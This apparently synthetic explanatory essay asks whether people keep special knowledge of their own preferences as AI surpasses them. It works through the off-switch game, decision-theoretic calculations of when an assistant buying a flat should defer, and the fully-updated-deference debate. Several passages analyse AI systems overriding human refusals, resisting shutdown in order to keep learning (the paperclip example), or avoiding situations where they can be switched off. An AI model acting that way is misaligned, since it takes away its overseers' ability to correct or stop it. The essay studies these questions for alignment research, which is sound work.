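# Whether people keep privileged information about their own preferences as AI surpasses them

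## What it means to know one's own preferences best

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, such as tea over coffee. People mostly treat each other as the best authorities on their own preferences. If a friend says she would rather walk, people don't usually ask her for proof. Philosophers treat knowing one's own preferences as a form of self-knowledge, or knowledge of one's own mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have believed that self-knowledge differs markedly from knowledge of the external world, including other people's minds. They agree much less about what the difference is.

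Some AI safety research relies on the everyday assumption that people know their own preferences best. Nobody can write down everything people want, so one family of proposals has the machine learn it from what people do, especially when they object. Objections are useful for this as long as people know something about their own wants that the machine does not. Whether they still will once AI systems far exceed them at factual and practical tasks is an open question. The question is also ambiguous, because "Ana knows best what Ana wants" can mean several things, some of which are not about knowledge.

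### Ana and the flat

Ana is looking for a flat. Her AI assistant has far more information about the housing market than she does, including sale prices, surveyors' reports, planning applications and flood maps. It also has a lot of information about Ana, including six years of her messages, her bank statements, and a list of requirements she dictated in January (a quiet street, two bedrooms, close to her office). It proposes buying her a third-floor flat that fits the list and costs less than comparable flats nearby. Ana goes to see the flat and decides against it.

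A cruder version of this arrangement already exists. Fortune (2026) reported on a home seller named Levine who used ChatGPT as his estate agent. Levine had to prompt the system for instructions at every step instead of handing the work over, and he hired his own lawyer. Ana's assistant can complete the purchase by itself, so the outcome depends heavily on how it interprets her answer.

Ana may have said no because of something she knew about the flat. Perhaps she smelled damp behind the wardrobe, or heard the bar on the ground floor open at six. If the assistant had known this too, it would have dropped the proposal without changing its picture of Ana at all. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, note that even a machine with exact knowledge of a person's utility function (the function that scores how good each outcome is for her) may choose a course she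 knows to be disastrous if it lacks a key fact that she has.

Or the flat is just as the assistant described it, and Ana learned something about herself. Standing in the kitchen, she noticed that she dreaded living four minutes from her office. The January list was wrong about her preferences. She had this one all along but had not put it into words.

Alternatively, Ana may have had no preference to notice. This flat is quiet, another on the market is full of light, and she may never have weighed quiet against light before making up her mind at the viewing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes between kinds of gaps in a person's ranking. Some are "uniquely resolvable": a complete ranking lies behind the apparent gap, and she can find it by observation or introspection. Others are "multiply resolvable", meaning she could fill the gap in several ways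 and nothing yet determines which. Ana's gap is of the first kind if she discovers that she dreads living near work, and of the second if she has to settle the matter herself by choosing light. The two cases may look alike to the assistant, and quite possibly to Ana as well.

Ana may also refuse the flat without knowing better than the assistant whether it would suit her. She can grant that the flat is sound, that she would probably be happy there, and that the assistant is good at judging such things, and still refuse because it is her home and her money. Her refusal does tell the assistant that she does not want the purchase to go ahead, but its authority does not depend on this being new information, because the decision would be hers even if the assistant had predicted her answer exactly.

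The assistant has reason to distinguish these cases because each calls for a different response. If Ana refuses the flat because it is damp, the assistant should correct its file on the building but can leave the January list of her preferences alone. If she dreads living near her office, it should rewrite the list. If she has just decided to put light ahead of quiet, it should record a preference that did not exist the day before. If she simply refuses, it only has to stop. An assistant that mistakes an objection to damp for a dislike of third floors will keep proposing the wrong flats.

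### Preferences, stated and revealed

The encyclopedia's entry on preferences treats them as subjective comparative evaluations. They concern value rather than fact, belong to someone, and compare one thing with another. "Ana likes this flat better than the one by the canal" therefore reports a preference, but "Ana likes this flat" does not.

There is a complication in what the person is comparing. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks, as the same entry points out, depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Flats are like that. Ana's ranking of two flats mixes what she believes about life in each with how she ranks those lives. Decision theorists would write that she prefers flat $A$ to flat $B$ when

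$$\sum_o p(o \mid A)\,v(o) > \sum_o p(o \mid B)\,v(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the ways things might turn out, $p$ is how likely she thinks each one is if she buys that flat, and $v$ is how much she values it. The assistant's command of the housing market improves $p$. It does not, by itself, improve anyone's grip on $v$. The line between them is less clean than the notation suggests, though. How much the trams would bother Ana after a year is a prediction, so it belongs in $p$, and it is also a fact about Ana.

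Preferences can also change over time. Ana has a momentary preference as she stands in the kitchen, a considered one after a weekend with the survey, and a later one three years after moving in, and the three may differ. Some philosophers add an idealised preference, which is what she would prefer after thorough, calm deliberation with all the relevant information and no mistakes in her reasoning. According to the entry, nobody has an easy way to work out a given person's idealised preferences.

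Other people learn about a person's preferences in two ways. A stated preference is what she says she wants, in words, ratings or rankings, as in Ana's January list. A revealed preference is what her choices imply she wants. In the simplest formal version, an observer counts $X$ as at least as good as $Y$ for Ana if she has ever chosen $X$ from a set of options that also contained $Y$. Suppose Ana has rented three times, each time on a loud central street when quiet streets were available at the same rent. Her choices then conflict with her list, and the assistant must decide how much weight to give each.

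Choices also need interpretation before they can serve as evidence of preferences. In the entry's example, a man stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he hurries home. He still likes tea, but he learned something about the evening from the offer of cocaine, and an observer who missed that would misread his choice.

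When Ana says "I'd rather have the light one", an observer can treat her remark as behaviour, on a par with her bank statements as evidence, or as a report by someone with a view of her own mind that others lack. The second reading assumes that Ana is better placed to know her preferences, while the first leaves this open. Some economists go further and hold that preferences only capture patterns of choice. If they are right, a good enough model of what Ana chooses and would choose covers everything there is to know about her preferences, and she has no special standing. Their opponents, whom the entry calls mentalists, take a preference to be a state of mind, distinct from the choices it leads to. On their view, Ana could know something about her preferences that is missing from every record of what she does.

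### Correction and deference

A person corrects an AI system when they stop, reverse or redirect what it does or proposes. Ana's "no" is a simple example. Researchers call a system corrigible when it stays open to correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes corrigibility as an alternative to encoding all of human morality, and paraphrases requirements that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. These include that the system shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, and that it has no incentive to keep people from pressing it.

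An AI system defers to a person when it lets their correction decide what it does. Suppose the assistant hears Ana's "no", lowers its estimate that she will like the flat from 95 per cent to 88, and buys it anyway. It has used her correction as evidence, perhaps correctly by the rules of probability, but it has not deferred to her.

### Three claims about Ana

The access claim is that Ana has better evidence about her preferences than the assistant has. This is a comparison, so it can be true even if Ana is sometimes wrong about her preferences. Few if any philosophers now think people are infallible about all their mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother, because she trusts his insight. Kate does in fact trust her mother, so she is now wrong about her own attitude.

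Philosophers often use "privileged access" for two different ideas. In the narrow sense, privileged access is knowing one's own mental states more securely than others can know them. Peculiar access is knowing them by a method nobody else can use. Ana has peculiar access because only she can imagine waking up in the flat and feel her own reaction to the thought. But that reaction may be a poor guide to what she wants, in which case an outsider with better data could still come to know her preferences better than she does.

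Constitutive authority is the stronger idea that Ana's judgment or decision makes it true that she wants the lighter flat, roughly as a chair ends a meeting by announcing that it is over. She is not reporting a fact that already existed. In the philosopher McGeer's version, saying "I want to go to the beach" commits the speaker to acting in ways that fit the desire. People can predict themselves well partly because they can make their predictions come true. This probably doesn't cover everything. An itch just happens to a person, and Ana's sinking heart in the kitchen seems more like an itch than a decision.

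Decision authority is the right to settle a matter by choosing, whether or not the choice is well informed. On a related view, which some attribute to Wittgenstein, people's authority about their own minds is mainly a social convention, and someone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood how such talk works. Decision authority differs from this convention because it gives Ana the last word on the purchase rather than on how to describe her.

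Any one of the three can hold while the other two fail. Suppose Ana's mother is buying the flat with her own money for Ana to live in. Ana has access, because she can tell better than anyone that low ceilings oppress her. But they oppressed her before she noticed it, so noticing it didn't make it true, and the decision belongs to her mother.

Leave the money with the mother and go back to quiet against light, which Ana has never weighed. When she makes up her mind, she thereby comes to want the lighter flat. An hour earlier she had no better evidence than the assistant about which way she would go, and possibly worse, since it has six years of her hotel bookings to go on. Here she has constitutive authority without the rest. (Once she has decided she will normally know it straight away, so in ordinary life access follows close behind.)

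Suppose now that Ana is paying for the flat herself, and the question is which flat she will be glad to have in three years. An assistant with records of thousands of similar buyers might well predict this better than she can, and her opinion today does not make the answer true. She keeps only decision authority, which still lets her stop the sale by refusing to sign.

Progress in AI affects the three to very different degrees. Better data and prediction could refute the access claim outright. They do less to undermine constitutive authority, because until Ana decides, there is no fact about her ranking for the assistant to know. It can only predict her decision, and whether a correct prediction could replace that decision is a separate dispute. Decision authority is not a claim about knowledge, so the assistant cannot refute it by knowing more, but it could weaken one argument for it. People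 have often defended the right to run one's own life on the ground that nobody else knows one's feelings and circumstances so well, and that defence is only as strong as the access claim.

### Why it matters for AI

One standard reason for an AI system to accept correction is that the person correcting it knows something it does not. The computer scientist Stuart Russell builds on this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a motive to let people stop it, because it learns about their preferences when they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, reach a similar result in a simple game about an off switch. The machine's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about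 the person's preferences, together with the assumption that she is effective at acting on them.

On this account, a person can offer two kinds of information, facts about the world and facts about what she wants. She has less and less of the first kind to offer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) observes that AI systems increasingly outperform human experts and asks when people ought rationally to defer to them, and the margin has grown since. In property dealing, the trade discussed here, Fortune mentions studies in which AI could in theory handle most of a lawyer's tasks. Ana can still smell damp, but a cheap sensor in the wardrobe would detect it just as well. If her corrections are to keep giving a far more capable assistant much information, most of it will have to be about Ana herself.

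An AI could also have a reason to accept correction that does not depend on people knowing something it doesn't. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent that turns off when its overseer presses the button because that is what the overseer prefers, not because the press gave it new evidence. Christiano expects smarter agents to be better at predicting their overseers, so the progress that weakens Russell's reason would strengthen this one. An assistant built this way needs to understand that Ana wants it to stop when she says stop, and it would still have this reason to stop even if it knew everything else about her.

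There are two opposing positions on the informational reason. One is that a superintelligent AI would already have a good idea of what people want, so their corrections would eventually tell it little or nothing. This position is familiar from the debate that *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains for general readers. The other position is that being better than people at factual and practical tasks doesn't give an AI the evidence each person has about their own wants, so corrections can stay informative however far ahead the AI gets.

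## When a correction should change what an AI does

Ana's corrections could keep giving her assistant new information without giving it reason to stop. It might learn from her "no" and still expect buying the flat to turn out well for her. Whether it should then drop the purchase depends on how sure it was beforehand, how often she gets such answers wrong, and how bad an unwanted flat would be.

### The off-switch game

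The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has two players, a person and a robot considering one action, such as buying a flat. The robot moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Write $U$ for how much the action is worth to the person, with zero for nothing happening. The robot's payoff is also $U$, so it gains only what she gains. She knows $U$. The robot does not, and has only a set of possible values with a probability for each. (Here $U$ bundles the facts about the flat with how much she cares about them. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, pulls the two apart, giving the person private knowledge of her preferences and the AI private knowledge of the facts, while Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in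 *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, model private facts about the world and not about preferences.)

If the robot acts, it can expect $E[U]$, the average of $U$ over everything it considers possible. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. Deciding alone, it can therefore expect the larger of the two, $\max(E[U],0)$. Now suppose the person never makes a mistake, so that she allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. A robot that waits gets $U$ in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which makes waiting worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. And

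$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

because in every single case $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as either average. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good for her and might be bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant, Rob, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is better by only half a unit.

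The robot has an incentive to wait for the human's decision only because her choice reflects what the action is worth to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the robot's other two options, acting and switching itself off.

### Information that costs nothing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that the expected value of free information is never negative. That value is how much better one expects to do by learning something before acting than by acting now. Decision theorists usually credit the theorem to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

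Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a short proof that waiting for an experiment's result before choosing an act can't do worse, on average, than choosing now. Someone who chooses now has to pick one act for all the possible results, while someone who waits can pick the best act for each result, and at worst will pick the same act every time. Waiting does no better, though, if every possible result leads to the same act, even if the experimenter learns a great deal from the result.

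That exception matters a lot for Ana. Her correction is informative if it changes how likely the assistant thinks she is to want the flat, and decisive if it changes which act the assistant expects to be best for her. Only decisive corrections have any value in Good's sense. Ahmed and Salow give similar practical advice in *Don't Look Now*, which is to look before you leap when looking is a way to make your act depend on the answer.

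Gathering the information also has to use up nothing of value, and often it does. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure a crucial match is dry by lighting it. Asking a person takes up her time and attention. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* imagines a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up each mug and touches each cushion, and concludes that the best robot would sometimes act without asking. The essay also considers games that last more than one round. A robot that expects more rounds loses future opportunities by switching off, so when told to shut down, it may prefer to sit idle and then propose something else. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", largely fixes this, because she can then turn down one proposal without ending the game.

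### When Ana can be wrong

People make mistakes about what they want. Suppose that Ana's considered preference is what counts, and that she can get it wrong on the doorstep, for example when she is tired. Experiments on self-report would have to measure how often people make such mistakes, so the figures here are only illustrative.

The assistant has credence $p$ (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that she wants the flat, and $p$ is at least one half. The purchase is worth 10 to her if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't. Her yes or no is mistaken with probability $e$, whichever way the truth lies. Buying without asking is then worth

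$$10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1).$$

If the assistant defers, it buys only when she says yes. She says yes correctly with probability $p(1-e)$ and by mistake with probability $(1-p)e$, which makes deferring worth

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e).$$

Deferring is better when $e$ is smaller than $1-p$, the chance that the assistant would be wrong to buy. So the assistant should defer when she is less likely than it is to be wrong about the flat.

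If $p=0.6$ and $e=0.1$, buying outright is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5, so the assistant should be willing to ask her first unless the strain on her patience outweighs the 3-unit gain. If she says no, the assistant's credence falls to about 0.14 and it should stop.

Now let the assistant know her better, so that $p=0.95$, and leave $e$ at 0.1. Buying outright is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so on these numbers it should go ahead. Yet her "no" would still be strong evidence. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence, the assistant's credence after a refusal is

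$$\frac{pe}{pe+(1-p)(1-e)} = \frac{0.095}{0.095+0.045} \approx 0.68.$$

In a thousand cases like this one, Ana would refuse 140 times. In 95 of them she would be turning down a flat she wanted, and in the other 45 she would be right to refuse. Her refusal should therefore lower the assistant's confidence that she wants the flat from near certainty to about 0.68. At that probability, buying is still worth about 3.6 on average, while stopping is worth nothing, so her refusal isn't enough to change the assistant's decision.

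Suppose the assistant gets better at predicting Ana while she remains as fallible as before. Once $p$ passes 0.9, her refusals are no longer decisive, but they are still informative. At $p=0.99$, a "no" would lower the assistant's confidence to about 0.92. So the informational reason for deferring can disappear long before the AI knows everything about her preferences, because the AI only has to be wrong less often than she is. Fully updated deference, the problem of an AI that stops deferring because it has learned all it can, is the extreme case of this.

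Higher stakes alone don't give the assistant a reason to defer, because multiplying both the gain and the loss by a thousand leaves the comparison unchanged. Deferring becomes more attractive when the loss is large compared with the gain. If an unwanted purchase would cost Ana 100, because she could not easily resell it, while a wanted one is still worth 10, then with $p=0.95$ and $e=0.1$, buying outright is worth $9.5-5=4.5$ and deferring is worth $8.55-0.5=8.05$. After she says "no", the assistant's credence that she wants the purchase is still 0.68, as before, but buying would now lose about 25 on average, so her answer is now enough to stop the purchase.

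A severe possible loss raises the level of confidence at which the assistant stops deferring, but such a level still exists. At $p=0.99$, with the loss still at 100, buying outright is worth 8.9 and deferring is worth 8.81.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The person allows an action worth $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more error-prone person. They found the same trade-off between the person's mistakes and the robot's uncertainty. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't know.

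Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where deference ends in that model. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it does at least as well by waiting as long as

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 5, the person lets through an action that would leave her worse off by 10 about one time in eight. A robot with $\sigma=10$ will wait for her whenever its best estimate of the action's value to her lies between −10 and 10. If its uncertainty halves to $\sigma=5$, it will wait only when the estimate lies between −2.5 and 2.5. The width of this range is proportional to the square of the uncertainty, so as the robot learns about her, the range shrinks faster than the uncertainty does.

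### When both make the same mistakes

So far Ana has been equally likely to err whether the assistant was right or wrong about her. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in certain kinds of cases, and which kinds can matter as much as the number of mistakes.

Keep $p=0.95$, a loss of 100, and an Ana who is wrong in one case out of ten. Over a thousand proposals, the assistant is wrong about 50. Suppose her mistakes include all 50, so that she approves every flat she should have refused, and also refuses 50 that she wants. Deferring then leads to 900 good purchases and 50 bad ones, an average of 4, which is less than the 4.5 from not asking at all. Suppose instead that her mistakes never coincide with the assistant's. She refuses 100 flats she wants, but stops all 50 bad purchases, and deferring is worth 8.5. Her error rate is the same in both cases. (If an unwanted purchase costs only 10,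 the overlap makes no difference, because each of her mistakes then costs the same amount.)

The assistant's information about Ana's preferences is likely to overlap somewhat with her own, because it learned about her largely from her. Suppose she wrongly believed in January that she would enjoy living near her office, and put that on her list. The assistant now has the same error, and if she still believes it at the viewing, her "yes" will confirm it. Her corrections are most useful when they draw on something that never went into the assistant's data, such as the dread she felt in the kitchen. People can also forget about the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a decision-maker who treats an AI's signal as independent of her own when it isn't. She does worse both because the AI has less to add and because she counts the shared information twice.

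In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overlap on 3,957 items with known answers, including fact-checking and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Unaided panels of three people got 62.5 per cent right, and Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, got 65.3 per cent. Only the panels were right on 12.7 per cent of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78 per cent, but the methods the researchers tried for choosing between them added little on average.

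An earlier study with a different model, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found that people could have corrected the AI on only 8.9 per cent of items. Choosing between human and AI answers by their stated confidence raised accuracy by 0.4 points over the AI alone.

Neither study asked anyone about their own wants, so the percentages don't apply to Ana, but one of the findings may. When Shi and colleagues gave people three candidate answers from the model, with a short rationale for each, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The comparison is observational, so the suggestions may not account for the whole drop. But if preferences work in the same way, Ana will be more likely to say yes to a flat if the assistant explains why she will love it before asking her opinion, even when the assistant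 is wrong.

### Neth's objections

Neth argues that the off-switch game does not guarantee deference, partly because an AI might not value learning. Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility, but some agents make decisions in other ways. Those that give extra weight to the worst possible outcome may turn down free evidence because it might mislead them. Others have beliefs too vague to express as single probabilities, and *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem does not extend to them either.

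The theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will update correctly on what it learns. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so the experiment is of no use to him. Neth thinks any advanced AI should have a milder form of this worry, since exact updating is computationally intractable and physical machines can malfunction.

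These points undermine a proof that every AI will always want to learn, but they are weaker evidence that a typical AI won't. When $p=0.6$, asking Ana is worth 3 units more than buying outright. A one per cent chance of updating incorrectly could reduce that advantage by at most 0.1 units, because the values of buying and not buying never differ by more than 10. A risk that small would stop the AI from asking only if the information were worth almost nothing.

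Neth's other reason is harder to dismiss, because it applies even to an AI that meets all of Good's conditions. In the earlier example, Rob puts the value of the hotel between −10 and 90, and asking is worth half a unit more than booking if Alice's answer always matches her preference. If her answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth $40.5-41\epsilon$, which falls below the 40 he expects from booking once $\epsilon$ passes about 1.2 per cent. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. However small the error rate, Rob will book without asking once he is confident enough that she wants the hotel.

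Neth argues that an agent that always values information can still refuse to ask, because deferring also means giving up the option of hearing "no" and going ahead anyway. With a 2 per cent error rate, hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth 40 to Rob, who will book regardless, while being bound by her answer is worth slightly less. Ana's case has the same structure. At $p=0.95$ with equal stakes, an assistant that asks for her view and then buys the flat whatever she says expects 9, and one that is bound by her view expects 8.5. So the theorem about free information supports listening to her, but it supports obeying her only where her answer would determine the assistant's choice even if it were free to ignore her.

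Neth accepts that an AI with reasonable starting beliefs ought to overrule people who are probably mistaken. But part of the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers would not have to describe human preferences correctly in advance, because an uncertain machine would defer and learn. If people can err, whether the machine defers depends on its starting beliefs, and those may be just as hard to get right. Suppose the assistant's credence of 0.95 ought to have been 0.7. Deferring would then be worth 6 and buying without asking 4, but the assistant calculates 8.5 and 9, so it buys. The stakes could be far higher than a flat. Neth borrows another example from Russell, in which an AI is confident enough in its plan to stop climate change that it goes ahead without asking, and permanently turns the sky orange.

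A conditional version of the original result still holds. An AI that is unsure what someone wants has good reason to defer to her if she is wrong less often than it is, or if acting against her wishes would be much worse than missing an opportunity. Neth allows that Rob may still defer to Alice most of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is only boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

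Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. They still advised designers to err on the side of obedience, because they thought a real robot's model of people was almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

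### Agents that value being corrected

An AI that valued being corrected for its own sake would not follow this calculation. Suppose the assistant gives 1 extra unit of value to following Ana's answer. At $p=0.95$ with equal stakes, deferring is worth 9.5 and not deferring is worth 9, so it defers.

A fixed bonus stops working when the stakes rise, though. If they go from 10 to 1,000 either way, buying outright beats deferring by 50, which is far more than the bonus. A very large bonus causes a different problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a big reward for shutting down, which shuts down even when it is working properly and so does nothing useful.

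Carey also considers a robot that has to obey. In this example, there is a one-in-ten chance that programmers have put a sign error in the robot's reward function. If the robot decides whether to follow a shutdown instruction, its owner can expect a loss whatever she tells it. If obedience is hard-coded, she can expect a gain of 0.9 because she can stop the faulty version. She can do this without giving the robot any information it would treat as a reason to stop. However, a faulty robot may find a way to avoid situations in which she can shut it down.

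Other researchers try to build acceptance of correction into an AI's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that lead an AI to accept updates without relying, as the off-switch game does, on uncertainty about human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* criticises methods that fold every norm into one learned score, because they don't guarantee that an AI will obey the off switch when doing so conflicts with its task. The alternative is to rank deference strictly above the task, so that no expected benefit from the flat could outweigh it. An assistant with that ranking would stop at Ana's "no" whether its credence was 0.68 or 0.9999.

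## Whether an AI could learn everything a correction would tell it

Ana's assistant can have reason to overrule her while her refusals still tell it something. A more capable assistant might reach the point where they tell it nothing. The argument that it would runs like this:

1. There is a fact about what Ana wants.
2. Evidence can reveal that fact.
3. A capable enough AI will gather the evidence it needs.
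4. The truth about Ana is among the possibilities the AI considers.
5. So in the end her corrections will tell the AI nothing new.

This argument comes from the problem of fully updated deference, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised in response to the off-switch game. In that game, the AI has a reason to defer to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. Yudkowsky objected that the AI would do better to stay on, learn what they know, and then pursue the goal itself.

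*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, so the AI concludes that blue is wrong. Guessing between the other two would give it an even chance of being right, so letting itself be switched off is better than guessing if people, left alone, would achieve at least half of what they want. But the AI does better still if it refuses to switch off, finds out which of the two is right, and makes that. An AI that can predict this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

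Yudkowsky expects such an AI to stop learning while its picture of what people want is still badly wrong, because he thinks every learning rule that anyone can currently state would lead to that result. In an exchange with Russell in the same essay, he says that the AI stops looking, even if it is still uncertain, once further evidence isn't worth the resources needed to get it. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. Suppose Ana's assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she prefers quiet and a 40 per cent chance that she prefers light, with as much at stake either way. It will buy the quiet flat if it expects that no question it could ask her would change those figures.

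Simon Skade, who writes about AI alignment on an online forum, draws a similar conclusion about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of games that includes the off-switch game. Skade thinks these games give people little power to correct an AI that is generally smarter than they are, because corrections would matter only if the AI were somehow bad at guessing what people want. An obvious counterexample is a parent, who is far more capable than a baby but still learns from its crying. Skade replies that parents often think, sometimes correctly, that they know a child's interests better than the child does, and that a very capable AI would probably guess better than parents do. This may be true of bedtimes, but it is less convincing when a pin in the nappy is hurting the baby, because the parent finds out about the pin from the crying.

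### Whether there is a fact to learn

Ana may never have weighed quiet against light, in which case there is no ranking for the assistant to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection to Russell's approach, using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. If Berlin is right, the "true utility function" the AI tries to estimate does not exist. Russell's approach allows for uncertainty about which utility function Ana has, but not about whether she has one.

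This is a good objection to the claim that the AI will have learned what Ana wanted all along, but it does much less to show that her corrections will stay informative. The assistant may still be able to predict her choice before she makes it. If it predicts correctly and with confidence, it learns nothing when she announces that she has chosen light, even though her preference is only a minute old. Denying that she has settled preferences is therefore not enough to show that her corrections will stay informative. Her decisions must also be hard to predict.

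### The same choices from opposite wants

Suppose there is a fact about which kind of street Ana prefers. She has chosen between lively and quiet streets many times, taking the lively street when she views flats by day and the quiet one when she views them after dark. Two explanations fit this pattern.

| Viewing | Her choice | If she wants a lively street | If she wants a quiet street |
|---|---|---|---|
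| By day | Lively street | She chose well | She chose badly, because the bars were shut and she couldn't hear them |
| After dark | Quiet street | She chose badly, because crowds put her off at first and she would soon have enjoyed them | She chose well |

Both accounts predict every choice she makes, by day and by night, so watching her view another hundred flats won't show which is right. But the assistant would buy a different flat under each account. Asking her may not settle the question, because if she says she wants quiet, a defender of the first account can add that people like to give answers that sound sensible.

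Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases. Together these produce her policy $\pi$, which is what she would do in every situation:

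$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ has to infer the reward function $R$ from it. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. In a less trivial case, someone who always picks the best option according to $R$ behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite, $-R$, and always picks the worst option according to $-R$.

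Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes an AI that already knows the person's whole policy and can predict everything she does, so more data would not help it. It would learn nothing from her corrections, but it could still be wrong about what she wants. The conclusion of the five-step argument can therefore be true even when the premise that evidence reveals her preferences is false.

This ignorance could do a lot of harm. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an AI can't narrow down a person's reward function, then whatever it does for that person is at least half as bad as the worst it could have done, under some reward function.

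Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this problem can't be solved by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in the milder case where several theories fit their data. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate both the planner and the reward function. Among the shortest are programs for a person who wants nothing and just happens to act as she does, and for a person who always wants to do exactly what she is doing. Reversing both the planner and the reward function barely lengthens the program, so simplicity can't distinguish Ana's preferences from their opposites. They also conjecture that any description people would find reasonable is longer than those first two, since it has to explain her biases in detail, including, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

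Economists face the same difficulty even without perverse planners. A person's choices depend on what she wants, what she believes, and how heavily she discounts the future, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why her choices alone do not determine all three. Even an observer who knew her beliefs and her discount rate could not work out what she wants from her choices alone. Suppose Ana faces ten situations with three options in each, so the observer has 30 rewards to work out. The probabilities of her choices in each situation must add up to one, so her behaviour provides only 20 independent numbers, and the other ten have to come from assumptions.

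### Which assumptions would settle it

One assumption is enough to decide between the two accounts of Ana. If we assume that people judge a street's noise better when they can hear it at bedtime, then her choice after dark was the right one and she wants quiet. No record of her choices contains this assumption, because it is a view about which of those choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and compare the need for them to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

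One way researchers supply them is to study people in tasks where everyone knows what they want. A tennis player who is serving presumably wants to win the game, so an economist can assume this and infer her beliefs from her serves. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) similarly learns how people's behaviour relates to their wants from cases where the wants are known. The assistant could watch Ana play games with clear scores, learn what kinds of mistakes she makes, and assume that she makes the same kinds with flats.

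*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) is about training on human feedback, in which a system infers a reward function from people's choices between its outputs. The usual method assumes that people are equally reliable in every context. The alternative is to treat their choices as weaker evidence in contexts where a cognitive bias is likely to distort them, so something other than the choices has to identify those contexts.

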